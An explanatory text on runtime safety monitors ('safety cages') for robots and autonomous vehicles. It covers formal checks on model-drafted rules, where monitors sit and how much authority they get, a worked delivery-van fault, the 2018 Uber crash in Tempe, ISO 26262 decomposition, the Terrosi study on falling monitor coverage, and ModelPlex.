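A formal rule can only use terms that someone has defined. For the railway safety bag, "occupied" means that an axle counter has detected a train in the section. "Fuel temperature" has a unit and a sensor. "Weapon", "hazardous" and "private" have no such definition, and neither does a request in ordinary language. A person or a program has to translate them into defined terms before a rule engine can use them.

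If engineers do this in advance, they can review every definition, but they will not foresee every object and situation. A language model can handle new cases, but its translation may be wrong. GURU has the same problem, since it uses a language model to translate the engineer's request. In the example with 10,000 feet, the rules engine would apply its rules correctly, but to the wrong number.

Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, would draft specifications but have no authority to approve them. Independent checks would then test each draft. Suppose a robot must not bring anyone a weapon, and a model drafts the formula □ ¬pickup(knife). The proposed checks would give these results:

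| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Is the formula well formed? | Pass |
| Types | Is a knife something the robot can pick up? | Pass |
| Satisfiability | Can the robot obey the formula at all? | Pass |
| Traceability | Does the formula belong to a written requirement? | Pass |
| Observed behaviour | Does the formula fit recordings of the system? | Pass, if no recording includes another weapon |

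The draft passes every check, and the robot may still hand someone a hammer.

The checks are still useful because they would catch a misspelt object, a speed limit on something that can't move, or two rules that together forbid every action. But they cannot confirm that a formula means what its author intended, or that the list of rules is complete. Zheng and colleagues limit their proposal to cases where "correctness can be formally specified". To check a model's draft definition of a word like "weapon", engineers would already need a formal definition, which would make the draft unnecessary.

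Like the stop-sign rule, even a perfect formula fails if perception fails, for example if the camera software labels a knife as a ruler. Zheng and colleagues point out that errors in perception carry over into the symbols, and that the link between symbols and physical objects is often incomplete in open surroundings. They want perception software to attach its evidence and uncertainty to each label, and to report "unknown" when it can't identify an object. A cautious rule could then forbid the robot to pick up unknown objects, though the robot would refuse more often. This would not help if the software labeled the knife as a ruler with high confidence.

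Human review could catch some of the errors that formal checks miss. An engineer who reads "knife" in the draft might well notice that it omits hammers and scissors. Such review is practical for specifications that stay the same for months, but RoboGuard can write new formulas whenever its map changes, and nobody could review them all while the robot waits.

Engineers could reduce the problem by writing and reviewing one fixed rule, that the robot must never pick up anything labelled as a weapon, and having the model supply only the labels. The model could still mislabel a hammer, but it could no longer omit the rule or write it incorrectly. Testers could measure its error rate on a large set of labelled objects, which is much easier than judging whether a new formula matches the meaning of a sentence.

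## How the parts are combined into one architecture

A rule engine, a lidar detector and a safety controller each cover a different kind of failure, so a machine that works among people usually needs several of them. Engineers must decide where each check goes in the architecture, what it may do, which one takes priority when two conflict, and when the primary function gets control back.

### Position and authority

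A delivery van could have a check in each of four places:

| Position | Example | What it can catch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Is the camera image less than 0.2 s old? | A dead or slow sensor | A network that misreads a good image |
| Output | Could the van still stop after carrying out this command? | A dangerous command, before it takes effect | Brakes that don't respond |
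| System state | Is the van slowing down as fast as it should? | Worn brakes or ice | Anything that happens too fast to reverse |
| Hardware | Has the monitor's computer sent its regular pulse? | A crashed computer | A wrong decision by a working computer |

An input check acts earliest, but it rarely has enough information to determine whether a bad input is dangerous. For example, a blurred image matters in a busy shopping street but hardly at all in an empty yard. A check on the van's state uses better evidence because it measures what the van did, but it leaves the least time to respond.

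A check can warn, veto, correct or switch to the fallback. Warning only helps if somebody has time to act, as the VoloDrone's remote pilot usually would. A veto works if doing nothing is safe. ELEKTRA can refuse a command because the signal then stays red, but a van that ignores a command keeps rolling. A correction, such as projecting the command onto the nearest permitted one, preserves most of the primary function's plan. If the whole plan is wrong, for example because the network has missed a lorry, a correction doesn't help and the cage has to switch to the fallback.

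A false alarm does more harm when the check that raised it has more authority, so it makes sense to give each check only as much authority as its evidence justifies. For example, a check that detects an old camera image might lower the van's permitted speed, while only the stopping-distance check can trigger full braking.

### Conflicts and the return of control

Many conflicts between checks are easy to resolve. If one check requires light braking and another requires full braking, the van can apply the stronger of the two, as Kuutti's cage does. Engineers can also let a less trusted check add restrictions but not remove any. A learned detector could then make the van brake for a pedestrian the lidar check had missed, but it couldn't release the brakes. Synergistic Simplex departs from this rule by using learned lane information to reduce braking, which needs a separate justification.

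In other conflicts, neither side is stronger. If the van is on a railway crossing and an object appears in front of it, one rule requires the van to stop and another requires it to leave the tracks. Engineers have to rank such rules before the van drives, as the designers of Auto GCAS did when they put doing no harm above preventing collisions. It is often better to avoid the conflict. For example, the van could wait before the crossing until there is room for it on the other side.

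The designs in earlier sections return control under quite different conditions. Auto GCAS hands back control once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The pendulum's fallback keeps control until the pole is much steadier than it was when the fallback took over. Nesti's rover waits for a person after an emergency stop.

The primary function can resume once the danger has ended if that function is probably still working, as when a pilot has briefly lost consciousness and woken up. But a primary function that caused the danger for unknown reasons may cause it again as soon as it resumes.

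### One fault in a delivery van

Suppose an invented delivery van drives at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a neural network controls it using camera images. Its brakes act 0.5 s after a command and then slow it by 5 m/s every second, so it needs 15 m to stop. The designers add a buffer of 3 m. The cage uses all four families of tools:

- **Software checks** reject images older than 0.2 s and commands outside the permitted range.
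- **A geometric model** finds solid objects in lidar scans. Ten times a second, the monitor checks that the van would still have 18 m to the nearest object in its path after one more cycle.
- **Written rules** forbid driving with the cargo door open and determine when the network may resume after an emergency stop.
- **A hardware safety controller** expects a pulse from the monitor's computer every 0.1 s. If the pulse stops, it cuts the current that holds the spring-loaded brakes open.

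The van is 40 m from a builder's skip when a fault in the camera's software makes it keep sending the same image. That image was taken a moment earlier, when another vehicle hid the skip, so the network detects no obstacle.

| Time | Distance to skip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | The camera software starts to repeat the image. Each copy has a new time stamp, so it passes the age check. |
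| 0 to 2.1 s | 40 to 19 m | The network holds the speed at 10 m/s. The lidar detector finds the skip, but the van could still stop in time, so the monitor lets each command through. |
| 2.2 s | 18 m | One more cycle would leave only 17 m. The check fails and the fallback orders full braking. |
| 2.7 s | 13 m | The brakes take effect. |
| 4.7 s | 3 m | The van stops. |

The age check missed the fault because it tested the time stamp rather than the picture. A check that the picture changes while the wheels turn would have caught it within a few cycles. But designers will not think of every such fault, and the lidar check works whatever is wrong with the camera.

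If the monitor's computer had crashed at 2.2 s, before it could command braking, the safety controller would have detected the missing pulse 0.1 s later. With equally strong spring brakes, the van would have stopped 2 m from the skip.

Suppose the obstacle was a pedestrian who has since walked away. The lidar check finds a clear road, and a cage that does not latch would return control to a network that still receives the old image. The van would drive on with only the lidar check to stop it at the next obstacle. The release rule should also require that the camera image is changing again and that the network has detected the object that made the van stop. If the network never detected it, the van should wait for a remote operator.

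### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US transport accident investigators (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car was a modified Volvo with three possible protections. Uber's driving software could brake, Volvo's factory-fitted system could warn the driver and brake automatically, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. But Volvo's system was off, because Uber had set it to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars also interfered with each other, a problem engineers solved only after the crash.

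Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, changing the class several times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to calculate where she was going. It therefore predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. A monitor that tracked her as a solid object, without classifying her, would have kept those positions.

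The software detected an emergency 1.2 s before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

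When the second was over, Uber's settings allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², but only if this would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Besides delaying the braking, Uber limited how quickly it could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking then, within this limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

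The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators. Uber had removed one layer of redundancy by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it, and another by deciding, a few months before the crash, to have one operator in each car instead of two.

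After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. The two companies also agreed which system takes priority in which circumstances if both order emergency braking. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe, and had the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting the woman.

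Uber reported that removing the delay caused no increase in false alarms. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is little evidence about driving at 45 mph, the limit before the crash.

### How standards justify a cage

Safety standards let engineers rely mostly on the monitor to show that a system is safe. Under ISO 26262, the van's network could be labeled "QM", for quality management. Borg and colleagues explain that this label is for functions that are not safety-critical and need only a company's normal quality process.

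ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a requirement between two parts if the parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the requirement alone. An ASIL D requirement can become B plus B, C plus A, or D plus QM. The first two options do not suit a neural network, because it would still have to meet ASIL B, C or A. With D plus QM, the monitor and the fallback must meet the whole requirement. The safety argument then has to hold even if the network issues the worst possible command at any moment.

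*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes this arrangement as one of five ways to bring learned components into line with the standards. The learned component counts as not safety-related, and engineers build the monitor to the integrity level that the component would have needed. They must first find and remove the causes of any faults that could make both parts fail together or spread from one to the other. In the delivery van, they would have to examine the power supply, the clock and any sensor that both parts use.

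Another of the five ways is to use three or more learned components with different designs, training data and development teams. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that simultaneous errors in all of them might count as too unlikely to need further protection, if the components fail independently. Independence seems hard to establish for networks used on the same roads, since the same fog or low sun could cause errors in all of them.

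ASTM F3269, an aviation standard practice for run-time assurance, describes how to limit a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. This is essentially the Simplex architecture.

Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a non-AI safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. A safety cage built without machine learning belongs to the second group. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, which ISO and IEC planned to supply in a follow-up, TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262.

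### Why the two failure rates are hard to multiply

An engineer might instead want to count the network's own reliability toward the system's safety. Suppose the network creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous situations overall. An accident then happens about once in a million hours. But if the monitor misses 30% of the dangerous situations this network creates, an accident happens about once in 33,000 hours, thirty times as often.

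Both percentages could describe the same monitor. Suppose it catches every hazard in clear weather and half of those in fog, and engineers retrain the network until it makes far fewer mistakes in clear weather but just as many in fog. Per million hours of driving, the figures might be:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations in clear weather | 98 | 1.3 |
| Dangerous situations in fog | 2 | 2 |
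| All dangerous situations | 100 | 3.3 |
| Share that the monitor misses | 1% | 30% |
| Accidents | 1 | 1 |

Retraining has made the network thirty times safer by itself but has left the vehicle's accident rate unchanged. An engineer who kept using the old figure of 1% would expect one accident in 30 million hours and would underestimate the accident rate by a factor of thirty. If the retrained network also made more mistakes in fog, the vehicle would become more dangerous.

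### One monitor with five versions of a controller

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drove the car using camera images, and they saved five versions of it during training. The monitor, which was not trained, tracked objects across pairs of lidar scans, estimated their relative speed, and braked if the car was about to get too close to one.

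The researchers created 2,400 test drives by combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each version of the network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drive and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and prevented the hazard from arising. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented.

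The vehicle with the fifth version was safer than with the first at every traffic level. But compared with the second version, it was more dangerous:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor: version 2 | Version 5 | Coverage: version 2 | Version 5 | Crashes per km with monitor: version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
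| More vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| More of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

With more vehicles on the road, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. Further training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent and added some that it could not. An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

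With this many drives, the fall in coverage is much too large to be chance, but the difference in normal traffic between 0.120 and 0.125 crashes per kilometre could be. All five versions also came from a single training process and drove very badly, crashing once every one to three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common or large it is in real cars.

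The monitor was also far from ready for the road. It raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the safe simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although they probably came in clusters. The tests did not account for any accidents that braking in response to these false alarms might cause.

Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would worsen the loss of coverage. Kuutti's team trained a network this way, and the cage then intervened less often. The network could learn only from mistakes the cage had caught, so the remaining mistakes might be harder for the cage to catch. Kuutti's caged network did not crash in the tests, so the tests can't settle the question.

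Engineers who rely on a measured coverage figure therefore have to test the network and the monitor together again after every update. Zheng and colleagues also argue for testing the whole system instead of the model alone. In their proposed system, tests calibrate the monitor's thresholds, while formal verification supplies the safety rules.

A proof that the fallback can prevent every collision if it takes over while the vehicle is inside the safe envelope holds for any commands the network might send. But the proof depends on the model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

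### Checking the model with ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for monitoring whether a real system still fits the model in its safety proof. The proof covers everything the model allows, so a run that fits the model is safe. If a measurement does not fit, the proof no longer applies and a fallback takes over.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Every few seconds, a controller chooses how much water flows in or out, at most one litre per second. The model permits a flow f if:

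−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

Here m is the tank's capacity, x is the amount of water in it, and ε is the longest time until the controller's next decision. If a 100-litre tank contains 99 litres and the controller decides at least every 2 seconds, the inflow can be at most 0.5 litres per second, because at that rate the tank would be exactly full after 2 seconds.

The first check is whether the controller's choice is within these limits, as in an ordinary Simplex design. The second is whether the water behaved as the model predicts. If the controller chose 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 99.8 litres after 2 s. If the sensor measures 99.9 litres, water may be coming in from somewhere else. A simple level alarm would not go off, because the tank is not overflowing, but the proof does not cover the extra water.

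Software derives both checks from the model and proves them correct, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Engineers must therefore trust KeYmaera X. The soundness of its proofs depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of its code, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019).

Platzer also uses a bouncing ball to show how a check can expose a bad assumption. To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. This makes it easy to prove that the ball never rises above its starting height. But if a real ball hits the floor at 5 m/s and leaves it at 4 m/s, the check fails, because the model predicts 5 m/s.

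The real ball bounces lower than predicted, so it is in no danger of rising too high. ModelPlex can therefore raise a false alarm when the situation is safe but the proof does not cover it. A designer can avoid this with a broader model, such as one that allows any loss of speed, but the proof may then be harder.

Sensors on real machines are imprecise and may not measure everything in the model, so a check for an exact value would fail constantly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to such cases. Another problem is that the formulas use exact real numbers, which a processor can't handle quickly enough. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned the formulas into machine code through a chain of proofs and tested the result on an ordinary commercial robot.

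Even a perfect check can detect a bad assumption too late. In the delivery van's model, the van can brake at 5 m/s². On wet leaves it might manage only 3 m/s², but gentle stops at 2 m/s² would still fit the model. The problem would first appear in an emergency, when the van is 13 m from the skip and needs almost 17 m to stop. It would hit the skip at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h).

For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the difference between reality and the model has a known limit. If the van's designers plan for a deceleration of 3 m/s², the stopping-distance check needs a threshold of about 25 m instead of 18 m, and the van will brake 7 m earlier on dry roads too. A hard test stop at the start of each delivery round could detect worn brakes, so the designers could allow a smaller margin for brake wear, but it would not detect wet leaves further along the route.
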